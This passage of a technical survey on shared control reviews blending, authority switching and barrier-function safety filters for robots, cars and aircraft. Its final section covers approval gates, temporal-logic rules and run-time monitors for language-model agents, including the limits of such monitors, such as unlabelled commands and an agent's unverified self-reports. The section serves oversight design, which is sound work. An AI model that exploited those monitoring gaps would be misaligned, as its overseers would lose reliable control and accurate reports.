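The smallest change that achieves this is to lower both *x* and *y* from 0.5 to 0.29. If the operator's weight is 0.5, the automation should take the risky action with probability 0.08, since 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.29. The operator's weight can't be more than about 0.58, because above that the blended strategy would be too risky even if the automation never took the risky action.

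The left side of the inequality contains *x* times *y*, so the problem is nonlinear. In larger models, the software has to find both the blended strategy and the probability of failure from each state, and the equations multiply the two:

*p*(*s*) = Σ *σ*(*s*, *α*) · Σ *P*(*s*, *α*, *s*′) · *p*(*s*′),

with the first sum over actions and the second over next states. Nonlinear programs of this kind are hard to solve, and Jansen and colleagues could do so directly only for very small examples.

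For larger cases, the software uses a shortcut. It first adjusts the operator's model step by step until the model meets the bound, and calculates *p*(*s*) for the adjusted model. It then puts those values into the equations as fixed numbers, which makes the problem linear. The resulting strategy meets the bound but may change the operator's behaviour more than necessary.

Five people tried the system by steering a simulated wheelchair across a grid while a robot vacuum cleaner moved around at random. The software inferred a strategy from each person's commands. One participant's strategy reached the exit safely with probability 0.546, below the bound of 0.7. The blended strategy raised this to 0.747, but about a quarter of trips would still fail.

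The method handled a model with 14,400 states in 251 seconds. Adding a second moving obstacle to the smallest grid produced 82,944 states and 5.3 million transitions, which exhausted the computer's 8 gigabytes of memory.

### Finding the smallest change

Cubuktepe and colleagues later found a way to calculate the smallest change. Their variables are the expected number of times the blended strategy takes each action in each state. Dividing the number for one action by the total for the state gives the probability of choosing that action. The problem then becomes linear once the engineer sets a limit on how far the blended strategy may differ from the operator's.

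The software finds the lowest possible limit by bisection. It tries 0.5 first, then 0.25 if that works or 0.75 if it doesn't, and so on. Ten rounds locate the limit to within 0.001.

On a grid with 40,000 states, this method took 28 minutes, compared with 15 for the older method, but it changed the operator's probabilities by at most 0.048, compared with 0.373 for the older method. In a drone mission, the change depended strongly on the requirements. It rose from 0.054, with a required success probability of 0.7 and an expected time limit of 80 steps, to 0.598, with a required probability of 0.9 and a limit of 20 steps. The larger change leaves little of the operator's own strategy in some states.

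A small error in the human model could cancel a small correction. On the smallest grid, changing the operator's probabilities by about 0.03 was enough to raise the success probability from 0.546 to the required 0.7. If the operator's weight is 0.5, real choices that differ from the model by 0.06 in the wrong direction could bring the success probability back down to 0.546.

Cubuktepe and colleagues assume that the operator always tries to meet the specification and doesn't adapt to the assistance. But an operator who notices the wheelchair turning by itself may steer harder against the turn.

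### When an override is worth its cost

The operator has to keep giving commands under blending, but can rest under switching while the automation drives. Someone then has to decide when to switch. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, derive a rule for this by treating the operator and the automation as a team minimising one shared cost function.

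Suppose the automation is in control. Let *D* be the cost advantage of the operator, meaning how much lower the expected future cost would be with the operator in control. Taking over costs the operator *h*, for example in attention, and requesting a handover costs the automation *a*. If the operator overrides without such a request, control passes to the operator only with probability *p*. The options cost the following, compared with the operator already being in control:

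| Operator | Automation | Expected extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| waits | keeps control | *D* |
| overrides | keeps control | (1 − *p*)*D* + *h* |
| takes over | requests a handover | *h* + *a* |

If the automation requests a handover while the operator waits, the cost is *D* + *a*, which is never the best option.

Overriding is at least as good as waiting if *pD* ≥ *h*, and at least as good as a handover if (1 − *p*)*D* ≤ *a*. The operator should therefore override when

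*h*/*p* ≤ *D* ≤ *a*/(1 − *p*).

If *h* = 1, the cost advantage must be at least 2 when *p* = 0.5 and at least 4 when *p* = 0.25. The upper limit reaches these values only if *a* ≥ 1 in the first case and *a* ≥ 3 in the second. With *a* = 4, the operator should override for advantages from 2 to 8 if *p* = 0.5, and from 4 to about 5.3 if *p* = 0.25. Above these ranges, a handover has a lower cost.

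For example, let *D* = 3 and *a* = 4. Waiting costs 3 and a handover costs 5. Overriding costs 2.5 if *p* = 0.5, so it is the best option, but it costs 3.25 if *p* = 0.25, so the operator should wait.

No advantage justifies an override unless *p* ≥ *h*/(*h* + *a*), because otherwise the lower limit is above the upper one. With *h* = 1 and *a* = 4, this threshold is 0.2. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest estimating *p* from how often the operator has intervened, and alerting the operator if the estimate falls below the threshold. But an attentive operator who rarely intervenes because they are satisfied with the automation would have the same low estimate as one who has fallen asleep.

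### Two problems with the switching rule

The meaning of *p* is unclear. *Flip-Team*, a companion paper (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026), defines it as the probability that an attempted override succeeds, which might be below 1 because of a slow interface. In the paper with the quadrotor test, *p* is the probability that the operator chooses to override.

The formula fits only the first meaning, because it adds *h* only when the operator tries to override, whether or not control transfers. With the second meaning, the expected loss would be (1 − *p*)*D* + *ph*, and overriding would be at least as good as waiting whenever *D* ≥ *h*, whatever *p* is. The thresholds of 2 and 4 would both become 1.

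The rule also has an error when *p* is below the threshold. The choice is then between waiting and a handover, and a handover leads to a smaller loss only if *D* is greater than *h* + *a*. But under the published theorem, the handover begins as soon as *D* exceeds *a*/(1 − *p*), which is lower. With *h* = *a* = 1 and *p* = 0.25, this limit is about 1.33, so at *D* = 1.5 the team would accept a loss of 2 from a handover to avoid a loss of 1.5 from waiting. The error arises because the proof compares the handover with an override but not with waiting. Adding that comparison would correct the rule.

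### Three seconds of simulated flight

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the rule on a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, that had to descend to a target height. The simulated operator corrected errors faster than the automation, but at a higher cost. The switching costs were *h* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.2, so the threshold for *p* was 0.6. The value of *p* was 0.3 at the start, 0.7 during most of the descent and 0.4 near the end. The table shows averages over 1,000 runs:

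| Who is in control | Total cost | Switches | Time under operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching rule decides | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |
| Always the operator | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Always the automation | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Operator whenever the error is large | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |

The switching rule had a cost 6% lower than leaving the operator in control and 11% lower than leaving the automation in control. The paper's conclusion gives these reductions as 35% and 47%, which contradicts its table. The simplest rule, switching to the operator whenever the error was large, did worse than never switching.

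The test provides little evidence about real operators because it had no human participants and used invented values of *p*. Each run lasted only 3 seconds, and control changed hands almost twice in that time with no delay. Real drivers need nearly 3 seconds on average to take over a car. For more than half of each run, *p* was also below the threshold, where the published rule can choose the wrong option.

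In another simulation, a car had to stay in the centre of its lane. Banik and Hovakimyan report that switching reduced the worst-case cost by 18.65% compared with the automation alone, but by only about 1% compared with the operator alone. Overrides did not help produce this result, because *p* was 0.6, below the threshold of about 0.67 set by the costs.

All these calculations also assume that the operator and the automation have the same goal. *Flip Co-op* (2025), an earlier version of the work, extends the method to cases where their goals partly differ.

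### Why a low expected cost is not a safety guarantee

A strategy that minimises expected cost may allow crashes if preventing them adds more cost than it removes. Suppose one strategy never crashes, but its many interventions bring its cost to 3 units per trip. Another costs 1 unit per trip, excluding crashes, and crashes once in 1,000 trips. If a crash counts as 1,000 units, the second strategy has an expected cost of 1 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 2 units per trip, which is less than 3, so the solver selects it.

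Raising the penalty for a crash above 2,000 units would reverse this choice, but with any finite penalty, the solver will still allow a crash that is unlikely enough. The quadrotor's cost function penalises only distance from the target height and speed, so hitting the ground is treated the same as any other error of that size.

Engineers can instead make safety a constraint and minimise time or effort only among the strategies that satisfy it. The wheelchair's bound of 0.7 works this way, and so does the drone plan that never enters a danger zone. A constraint can still be weak, as the wheelchair's is, but the engineer has to state how much risk is acceptable, and no strategy can exceed that limit to save time or effort.

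### Plans that include asking for help

If the automation can ask for the operator's attention, asking is often better than waiting for the operator to become attentive. *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) adds such requests to the MDP as actions. The operator can take over only in certain mental states, such as full attention, and a request makes those states more likely. The solver trades off the probability of completing the task against the operator's effort.

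In one example, a robot arm puts objects in a box. It succeeds with 85% of small objects and 50% of large ones, while a person operating it remotely succeeds with 95% and 75%. Help is therefore more valuable for a large object. If there is one of each, the arm can pick up the small one itself while requesting the operator's attention for the large one. If three in four requests get the operator's attention, the first attempt at the large object succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 ≈ 0.69, compared with 0.5 without help.

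In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Cooperative Control and Adjustable Autonomy*, Mouaddib, Zilberstein and colleagues take a similar approach for robots exploring places where some parts are too risky for them to handle alone. Their plans specify when to request a supervisor's attention and when to transfer control. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) let a system learn from experience how much it can do alone, accounting for the cost of human help.

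*Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein, 2016) applies this idea to cars that can drive themselves only on some roads. Each state records who is in control, and each action specifies both a move and who should be in control next. Because a transfer can fail, the model includes the probability that it succeeds.

The probability that the driver fails to respond can affect which route the car should choose. Suppose one route takes 30 minutes but requires the driver to take over at the end of the motorway. If the driver doesn't respond, the car pulls over, which adds 20 minutes on average. A second route takes 33 minutes, and the car can drive all of it. If the driver fails to respond 10% of the time, the first route takes 32 minutes on average and is faster. If a sleepy driver fails to respond half the time, the first route takes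 40 minutes on average, so the car should choose the second.

The car uses a second model to choose how to ask. This model is a partially observable MDP, in which the decision-maker sees only imperfect signs of the true state. Here, the state includes the driver's attentiveness, and the signs come from sensors in the car. The model also tracks the time left and the last message sent. At each moment, the car can send a message or give up and pull over. Messages can become more insistent as time runs out, but too many will annoy the driver. Wray and colleagues tested the combined model on road data from ten cities and report that the driver and the car benefit from working together.

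The model leaves out overrides. Control passes only when the party holding it gives it up, so a driver can't take control from a car that doesn't release it. An engineer who needs overrides would have to add them, for example with an override probability like the one in the switching rule.

### Staying safe until help arrives

*Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Zilberstein, 2015) describes what such a plan should guarantee. A system is in a live state if it can still reach its goal, possibly with human help, and at a dead end if it can't. For example, a Mars rover that has stopped to wait for instructions is in a live state, but a rover with an empty battery that it can no longer recharge is at a dead end. A system is strong if it plans for human help and always avoids dead ends, even when people respond late or make mistakes.

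To build a strong system, Zilberstein proposes that the planner prioritise staying in a live state over minimising cost, so that no saving in cost can justify a dead end. The planner may also need actions that gain time, such as slowing down, and may have to override a human command that leads to a dead end. This takes some authority away from the operator, as any hard limit on commands does.

Whether a system counts as strong depends on the model of the human. Zilberstein assumes that people eventually do what the system needs, an assumption that plays the same role as the delegation probability in the drone game. Without it, the rover can stay safe forever but may never finish its mission.

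Wray and colleagues also assume that a car can always abort a transfer safely by pulling over. This isn't true in a tunnel or on a bridge without a hard shoulder. If the driver has to take over soon after a tunnel, the car should therefore complete the transfer before entering it, or pull over while it still can.

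## Safety filters that limit commands

The safety filter in the car example let the driver accelerate until only full braking could prevent a collision, and then braked fully. A filter can intervene earlier and more gently if it uses a control barrier function. This function assigns each state of the system a number that is non-negative while the system is safe, and a rule limits how fast that number may fall.

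### A margin and a limit on how fast it shrinks

Suppose a remotely driven robot must stay at least 5 metres from an obstacle. Let the margin *m* be the distance minus 5, so the robot is safe while *m* ≥ 0. The rule is

d*m*/d*t* ≥ −*r* · *m*,

where *r* is a rate that the engineer chooses. At a distance of 9 metres, the margin is 4 metres. With *r* = 0.5 per second, the robot may approach at no more than 0.5 × 4 = 2 m/s. If the operator commands 3 m/s, the filter reduces this to 2.

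The speed limit falls as the robot gets closer, to 1 m/s at 7 metres and 0.5 m/s at 6 metres. If the operator keeps pushing forward, the margin shrinks to about 1.5 metres after 2 seconds and 0.3 metres after 5, but never reaches zero. If the robot starts too close, at 4 metres, the margin is −1 metre and the robot has to back away at 0.5 m/s or faster.

This margin works because the robot can change its speed instantly. A car can't, and at 5.1 metres from an obstacle with a closing speed of 10 m/s, no brakes would be strong enough. A function therefore counts as a control barrier function only if some available command satisfies the rule in every safe state. For the car, a suitable margin is the gap left over after full braking, *m* = *d* − *v*²/(2*B*). The rule then limits the acceleration *a* to

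*a* ≤ *B* · (*r* · *m*/*v* − 1).

Full braking (*a* = −*B*) always satisfies this condition while *m* is non-negative. For the driver who is 20 metres behind another car and closing at 10 m/s, with brakes that can provide 8 m/s² of deceleration, the margin is 13.75 metres. With *r* = 0.5, the acceleration limit is −2.5 m/s², so the filter immediately replaces the driver's command of +1 m/s² with moderate braking. With *r* = 1, the limit is +3 m/s² and the driver's command passes unchanged. Both filters prevent the collision, but the one with the lower *r* interferes sooner.

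### Finding the nearest permitted command

At each instant, the filter solves a small optimisation problem. If *c* is the command it receives, it looks for the command *u* that

minimises |*u* − *c*|² subject to d*m*/d*t* ≥ −*r* · *m*.

If *c* already satisfies the rule, the answer is *c*. In the robot example, the rule limits only the speed towards the obstacle. An operator who commands 3 m/s forward and 1 m/s sideways gets 2 m/s forward and 1 m/s sideways. Slowing the whole movement by a third would also be safe, but it would change the command slightly more.

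Each further obstacle adds another rule, and rules can conflict. A robot that is too close to the obstacle in front has to back away, but an obstacle behind it may forbid this, and then no command satisfies both rules. *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints* (Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues, 2025) presents a controller that prevents this situation for certain kinds of obstacles. It permits a command only if a permitted command will also exist at the next step. In a simulated task with 66 participants, the controller improved performance, reduced workload, and increased trust and the feeling of control.

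The filter also doesn't plan. If the operator drives straight at the obstacle, the nearest permitted command is a slower approach, so the robot creeps towards the 5-metre line instead of going around the obstacle.

When two parties share control, the engineer has to decide which commands the filter limits. Suppose the speed limit is 2 m/s, the operator commands 3, and the automation adds 0.5. A filter on the operator's command alone reduces it to 2, but the automation then brings the total to 2.5, over the limit. A filter on the sum reduces 3.5 to 2. A filter that can only reduce the automation's share leaves the robot moving at 3, so it can't guarantee that the robot stays within the limit, though it can guarantee that the automation doesn't push the speed further over it.

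### A racing filter that corrects the driver

*Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for a realistic car-racing simulator. The researchers didn't know the simulator's equations, so they trained a neural network to estimate the margin instead of using a formula. The network predicts the smallest distance the car will have from the track edge or another car if the safest possible driving starts now. It also predicts this margin for each command the driver could give, assuming that the safest driving starts one step later. The filter permits a command if its predicted margin is at least 70% of the current one. For example, if the current margin is 2 metres, the command has to leave at least 1.4 metres.

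Training the network took more than three weeks. The network isn't exact, so the mathematical guarantee doesn't apply to the real filter. Oh and colleagues trained a second network to drive as safely as possible. When the filter searched all possible commands for the nearest permitted one, it wasn't safe enough, so they limited the search to mixtures of the second network's command and the driver's. This made the filter safer, but the command it finds may not be the nearest permitted one.

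They tested the filter on 83 people, most of whom had no racing experience. Everyone drove for 5 minutes without help, 10 minutes in their assigned condition, and 5 more minutes without help. In the middle session, 29 people had the new filter and 25 had none. Another 29 had a last-resort filter, which uses the same networks but acts only when the margin reaches zero, when it replaces the driver's command completely. Participants knew only that they might receive AI assistance.

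| New filter | Compared with no filter | Compared with the last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the track | significantly less often | no significant difference |
| Collisions | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Feeling of control | no significant difference | significantly stronger |
| Feeling of smoothness | no significant difference | significantly better |
| Satisfaction | significantly higher | significantly higher |

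The new filter was active for 30.3% of the driving time, compared with 19.7% for the last-resort filter, but it made smaller corrections. Drivers seem to mind a few large corrections more than many small ones. Measuring interference only by how often each filter acted would have favored the last-resort filter, which drivers liked less.

Oh and colleagues conclude that their filter doesn't compromise the driver's sense of control, but their data don't fully support this. The group without a filter gave the highest average ratings for control, and groups of 25 to 29 people may be too small to reveal a modest loss.

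The result for collisions has a simpler explanation. During training, the other car drove normally and didn't try to cause a crash. If the filter had to allow for an opponent that might swerve into the driver at any moment, it would never permit overtaking. Oh and colleagues assumed normal driving to keep racing possible, and gave up the guarantee against collisions. Some drivers also left the track while overtaking too fast, which may have kept collisions low in the group without a filter.

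The last session tested whether people had come to rely on the filter. Average lap times got worse in both filter groups once the filter was gone, while the unassisted group kept improving. These differences weren't statistically significant, and 10 minutes is too short to show what years of assisted driving would do.

### Filtering the blend on a robot arm

*A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) applies the safety filter after blending the operator's and the automation's commands, because blending two safe commands can produce an unsafe one. The operator and the automation each propose a position for the hand of a robot arm, and the software averages them, giving the automation less weight when the two disagree. The BarrierIK program then calculates joint angles that bring the hand close to the blended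 position while every part of the arm obeys a barrier rule for nearby obstacles.

In simulations, they compared BarrierIK with a program that ignores obstacles and one that treats closeness to an obstacle as a cost. The cost-based program can accept a collision if avoiding it would take the hand too far off course. Each program ran 40 times on each of two tasks, without an operator. The table shows the average number of collisions per run:

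| Task | Ignores obstacles | Treats closeness as a cost | BarrierIK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching through a shelf | 44.1 | 19.3 | 16.8 |
| Avoiding moving obstacles | 13.4 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

With BarrierIK, the arm had slightly more collisions than with the cost-based program when the obstacles moved. However, it spent less time in contact with obstacles in both tasks, and its collisions were shallower, although its joints moved more jerkily.

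BarrierIK had collisions because it doesn't enforce its rule perfectly. It moves the arm in discrete steps and approximates the rule at each one, so the arm can end up slightly inside an obstacle before the next correction. It also ignores how fast obstacles are moving. The shelf task was especially hard because the path the hand had to follow touched the edges of the frame.

In the user study, 10 people wearing virtual-reality headsets used the arm to put three cubes in a basket. They tried all three programs, each with and without help from the automation. Most combinations succeeded in about 80% of trials. Without BarrierIK, the automation's help tended to increase collisions. BarrierIK reduced them, but collisions were lowest when people used it without the automation's help. The safety benefit therefore seems to come from the filter rather than the automation's help.

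Some participants preferred neither assistance nor obstacle avoidance, and others preferred assistance with BarrierIK. Assistance with BarrierIK had the highest combined score for workload, control, assistance and safety, but no difference between any two combinations was statistically significant.

A test with a legged robot had a similar result. In *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (2025), the automation had a weight of 0.3, which fell to 0.1 whenever the operator moved the joystick. Operators had to do less than under manual control, but safety didn't improve significantly.

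### Limiting the automation and leaving the pilot alone

In *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, Uzun and Yildiz (2026) filter only the automation's command and leave the pilot's unchanged. The aircraft receives the sum of the two. The filter can always reduce the automation's command to zero, so the optimisation problem always has a solution.

The filter keeps the pilot's workload between two limits. Workload here is the square of the pilot's command plus the square of the command's rate of change. The lower limit is there because a pilot with too little to do may lose track of the situation. Both limits have to change during the flight, since some manoeuvres take more work than others.

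In an earlier design, Uzun and Yildiz calculated the limits from the actual flight, which the automation also affects. They found that faulty assistance can then shift the limits along with the flight. For example, suppose the upper limit is always 20% above the workload of the past minute. If a slowly growing fault raises workload by 15% every minute, workload never reaches the limit but doubles in five minutes (1.15⁵ ≈ 2.01).

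They address this by simulating the same flight without assistance. The simulation starts from the aircraft's actual state when the automation switches on, and a simulated pilot follows the same target. The filter calculates the workload limits from this simulated flight, which the automation can't influence. Another barrier function keeps the real aircraft close to the simulated one.

They tested this in simulation on an F-16 fighter whose pilot had to follow a changing pitch angle. The pilot alone had a typical error of 0.0613 radians, or about 3.5 degrees. The table shows how the automation changed this error:

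| Automation | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| works properly | −30.2% | −12.9% |
| drifts steadily | +13.8% | +0.9% |
| stays frozen at one value | +7.5% | −0.5% |
| pushes the wrong way | +61.9% | +11.1% |
| pushes 35 times too hard | +76.7% | −13.3% |

The filter removed most of the harm in every case. Automation that pushes too hard may still push in the right direction, so limiting it can leave useful help, as in the last row. The filter also removed more than half the benefit of properly working automation, because it keeps the flight close to what the pilot would have done alone.

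This restriction could be dangerous. If the pilot would fly into a mountain without assistance, a filter that keeps the aircraft near the unassisted flight also limits how far the assistance can steer it away. The guarantee covers workload and closeness to the simulated flight, but not the safety of that flight.

The proof also needs a model in which the pilot and aircraft are stable without assistance. Switching off the automation is a safe fallback only if the real flight then stays close to the simulated one, which requires disturbances to die out on their own. Uzun and Yildiz justify this assumption by considering a well-trained pilot. It would not hold for a pilot who overcorrects more with every swing of the nose, who might be the pilot most in need of assistance.

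In these tests, the same mathematical model served as both the "real" pilot and the simulated one, so the filter's model of the pilot was perfect, as it would not be with a real person. The filter also needs accurate information about what the pilot is trying to do. If the pilot turns to avoid another aircraft, the simulated pilot keeps following the old target. Because the two flights no longer match, the filter may reduce useful assistance, though it still passes on the pilot's own command.

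### Operator input that fades near danger

Guo and colleagues limit the operator with the factor *κ* described earlier, which multiplies the operator's velocity command and falls to 0 near forbidden regions. If *d* is the distance to the nearest forbidden region, *d*ₛ the safety distance and *ε* the width of the buffer,

*κ* = *ρ*(*d* − *d*ₛ) / (*ρ*(*d* − *d*ₛ) + *ρ*(*ε* + *d*ₛ − *d*)),

where *ρ*(*s*) = e^(−1/*s*) for positive *s* and 0 otherwise. This formula makes the operator's influence change smoothly. With a safety distance and a buffer of 1 metre each, *κ* is 1 at 2 metres, 0.5 at 1.5 metres and about 0.065 at 1.25 metres.

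The factor applies to the whole command, whatever its direction. If the robot is 1.25 metres from a forbidden room and the operator commands 1 m/s away from it, only 0.065 m/s gets through. A barrier filter would pass this command unchanged. The fading method therefore restricts the operator more than safety requires, but it doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem. Gao and colleagues describe their remote-parking system as an improvement on the fading method, because the driver may do anything that keeps a parking bay reachable.

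In the simulation described earlier, the fading method kept the robot out of a forbidden room. Guo and colleagues also used a real robot in one experiment, but the task had no forbidden room, so the experiment didn't test this protection.

### Whether a machine should ever override a person

The racing filter, BarrierIK and the fading controller can all stop an operator from doing what they intend. Li and colleagues consider this unsafe, mainly because the environment is hard to model fully. They were objecting to a 2012 design by Vasudevan and colleagues, which uses a driver's past behaviour to predict what they will do and replaces their input when the threat is high enough.

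The racing study is the best evidence here for overriding. Inexperienced drivers left the track less often when a filter could change their commands, and they liked the experience better. But the study doesn't resolve the objection about modelling, because the networks learned on the same track, with the same kinds of car and the same ideal weather as in the test. The simulator also supplied the positions of both cars, so the study didn't test how the filter handles obstacles that sensors miss or falsely detect.

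Li and colleagues offer no experiment to support their view. The 737 MAX shows that automation acting on a false sensor reading can be deadly, and the F-16 simulations show how much harm faulty assistance can do when nothing limits it. Neither shows how often such faults occur compared with the human errors a filter would prevent.

Whether a safety filter does more good than harm can depend on how often its sensors report obstacles that aren't there. Suppose driver errors would cause 100 crashes per million kilometres, and a filter prevents 90 of them, but one in ten needless emergency stops causes a crash. At 10 false reports per million kilometres, the filter causes 1 crash and prevents 90, but at 1,000 it causes 100 and does more harm than good.

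The objection also applies in part to Li and colleagues' design. Their monitor calls the driver only when it recognises a dangerous move by another car, so it may not call them if something happens that the model leaves out. A driver who notices the danger can still take over, whereas a filter with final control over the commands may leave the driver unable to correct a mistake they can see. This advantage is smaller at level 3, where the driver doesn't have to watch the road.

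Engineers can allow for some modelling errors by making the filter more cautious. If the robot's distance sensor may be wrong by up to 1 metre, the filter can treat a reading of 9 metres as 8, which lowers the speed limit from 2 to 1.5 m/s. This works for errors of a known size, but not for an obstacle the sensor doesn't detect. The case for overriding is therefore strongest in places engineers can measure thoroughly, such as the space around a factory robot, and weaker on an open road.

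Some designs try to reduce the need for overrides. Oh and colleagues suggest adding a layer that coaches the driver with signals before the filter has to act. CITRIS's research project *Human-centered Automation* proposes automation that "nudges" a system into situations that people can control more easily. For a car, this might mean leaving a longer gap before the driver has to take over. A mistaken nudge does little harm, since the driver loses a few metres of road but can still brake and steer.

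## Formal checks on language-model agents that work with people

Suppose an office worker tells a language-model agent to "sort out the unpaid invoices". The agent reads emails, opens files, drafts payments and asks the worker to approve some of them. The two share control less evenly than a driver and a car do, and the worker mostly approves, interrupts or reviews. The goal is given in plain language instead of a formula, and the agent can combine its tools in ways that nobody listed beforehand.

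Language models, like drivers, have no complete specification, so both the human and the AI are now hard to model. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) makes the problem easier by separating the system into four parts. The model proposes actions. The harness is the ordinary software around the model, which gives it tools, holds the passwords and asks for approval. The environment is the accounts and files where actions take effect, and the delegator is the person or institution that hands over the task.

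Engineers can verify the harness, which acts as a safety filter for office work if every action has to pass through it. A proof can then treat the model as an adversary that may propose any action, because the harness decides which ones are carried out.

How much a harness can check depends on the form of the action. A call such as pay(recipient, amount) names the operation and its details, so software can compare them with a rule. Zhu and Cai consider such calls much easier to check than the same operation done through a screen. The position of a click doesn't show whether the button there means "save" or "send".

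### Plans, approvals and interruptions

*Terminal Is All You Need* (De Masi, 2026) describes how people work with coding agents in a text window. In one example, a user asks for checks on a web form. The agent proposes to check the email format and password strength and to update the tests. The user drops the password check and adds a check that usernames are unique, and the agent revises its plan. In another, the agent shows the exact lines it proposes to change in a file and waits for a yes or no.

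These are two of the five main ways in which people share control with an agent:

| Mechanism | What the person does | When it can prevent harm |
|---|---|---|
| Joint planning | Edits and accepts a plan | Before work starts, if the plan reveals the problem |
| Permission mode | Chooses which kinds of action need approval | Before work starts, for the kinds they restrict |
| Approval | Accepts or rejects one action | Just before the action |
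| Interruption | Stops or redirects the agent | At any time, if they are watching |
| Final review | Inspects the result | Afterwards, if they can still undo it |

Permission modes range from letting agents only make suggestions to letting them act entirely on their own. A single product can also combine mechanisms. OpenAI designed its Operator agent to ask the user before taking actions with real-world consequences, to require active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and to decline some high-risk tasks.

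When an approval step requires an office worker to confirm a payment, the payment waits until the worker responds. The proof therefore needs no assumption about response times, unless waiting is itself harmful. A proof about a takeover request in a car does need one, because the car keeps moving towards the obstacle while the driver doesn't respond.

### An approval rule as a formula

The rule "no irreversible action before approval" becomes

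¬execute(*x*) W approve(*x*), for every irreversible action *x*.

W is "weak until", as in the earlier rule for biometric matches. Two short logs show why *x* has to be one exact action:

| Step | Log A | Log B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads an invoice for €400 | Agent reads an invoice for €400 |
| 2 | Agent proposes to pay €400 | Agent proposes to pay €400 |
| 3 | Worker approves paying €400 | Worker approves paying €400 |
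| 4 | Agent pays €400 | Agent reads a corrected invoice for €460 |
| 5 | Agent files the invoice | Agent pays €460 |

Log A passes because the approval at step 3 comes before the payment at step 4, and the other steps are reversible. Log B fails at step 5 because nobody approved a payment of €460, though that may well have been the right amount.

A looser formula, ¬pay W approve, would accept Log B. It would also accept every later payment, because one approval satisfies it for good.

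Even the exact formula allows the agent to pay the approved €400 twice. To prevent this, engineers can give each payment its own number and add

□(execute(*x*) → ○□¬execute(*x*)),

which means that no action happens more than once. They can also make old approvals lapse when the worker presses stop:

□(stop → (¬execute(*x*) W approve(*x*))).

A person can approve a plan instead of approving each action separately, with the rule that the agent executes only actions in the plan. This works if the plan is specific. For example, "Update the tests" leaves it unclear whether the agent may also change a settings file that the tests use.

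To enforce the approval rules, the harness only has to track whether each proposed action is waiting, approved or finished. This approval gate is small enough for a model checker to search every state and prove that the gate follows the rules for every possible sequence of proposals, without assuming anything about the language model.

### What a run-time monitor can establish

A run-time monitor checks an agent's log as the agent works. A monitor placed between the agent and its tools can block an action that breaks a rule, but one that only reads the log reports a violation, such as a prohibited email, after it has happened.

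Either kind can detect a broken safety rule as soon as the forbidden step appears. Like the monitor that calls the driver, neither can detect a broken promise such as "eventually send a report" unless the promise has a deadline.

A check that finds no violations covers only the actions in the log, and its result depends on how engineers have labelled them. Deleting a file, for example, is reversible only if there is a backup. An agent that writes its own commands will eventually produce one that nobody has labelled. Treating unlabelled commands as irreversible is cautious but leads to more approval requests.

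The log also has to come from a reliable source. Zhu and Cai call an agent's work verifiable only if evidence outside the model's account can confirm the outcome, any important side effects and compliance with the rules. If the model writes "payment approved and sent", a monitor should look for the click in the harness's records and for the payment in the bank's records. In the research they reviewed, Zhu and Cai found more convincing evidence that agents can take more kinds of action than that anyone can verify what agents do.

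The click shows that somebody pressed "approve", but the monitor can't tell whether they read the request.

### Turning an operator's instructions into temporal logic

Engineers can write the approval rule once, but an operator's instructions change with every task. In *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026) use a language model to translate the instructions into signal temporal logic, which adds measured quantities and time limits to LTL. For example, ◇[0,30] *g* means that the vehicle reaches *g* within 30 seconds.

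Software then checks whether the vehicle can carry out the mission:

1. It splits the formula into parts joined by "and".
2. For each part, it calculates all the starting states from which some way of steering satisfies that part, whatever the disturbances. This set is called a backward reachable tube.
3. If the vehicle's starting state is in all of these sets, a planner looks for a route. Otherwise the software rejects the mission, and the language model explains to the operator which part is impossible.

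In one test, a school bus had to visit three stops within 30 minutes, starting at 8:30. A school zone was closed until 9, and an obstacle blocked the only other route to the third stop. GPT-4o called the mission feasible, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 gave no firm answer. The reachability check correctly rejected the mission for all three. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better, but the check doesn't rely on a language model to judge feasibility.

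In another test, Choi and colleagues inserted a requirement to be in two separate areas at once. The software identified this requirement as the problem, and the language model suggested visiting the areas separately. Splitting the formula also made planning faster, cutting the time to plan one 30-second flight for a small drone from 286 seconds to 41.

The check can accept an impossible mission because, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge, every part may be feasible when the whole is not. Suppose a bus has 30 minutes to visit two stops, each 20 minutes away in opposite directions. It can reach either stop in time, but visiting both takes 20 + 40 = 60 minutes. The planner would then fail to find a route, so the mistake wastes time but doesn't endanger anyone.

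Splitting can also make an achievable mission impossible. At the finer settings, the software replaces "stay out of the room until you have the key" with "stay out of the room throughout, and get the key". A robot that has to fetch the key and then enter the room can't satisfy this version.

A wrong translation is more dangerous. In the school-bus test, an obstacle on the map ran from *x* = 4 to *x* = 7, but in GPT-4o's formula it ended at *x* = 6. The model seems to have numbered the squares instead of using their edges. A bus at *x* = 6.5 could satisfy that formula while inside the obstacle. A feasibility check isn't designed to catch such errors, and a smaller obstacle only makes the mission look easier. Choi and colleagues also give their software the true map, which helps with misplaced obstacles but wouldn't reveal a missing deadline. The operator might notice either mistake by checking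 the planned route and its timing before approving it.

### How FormalJudge divides the work

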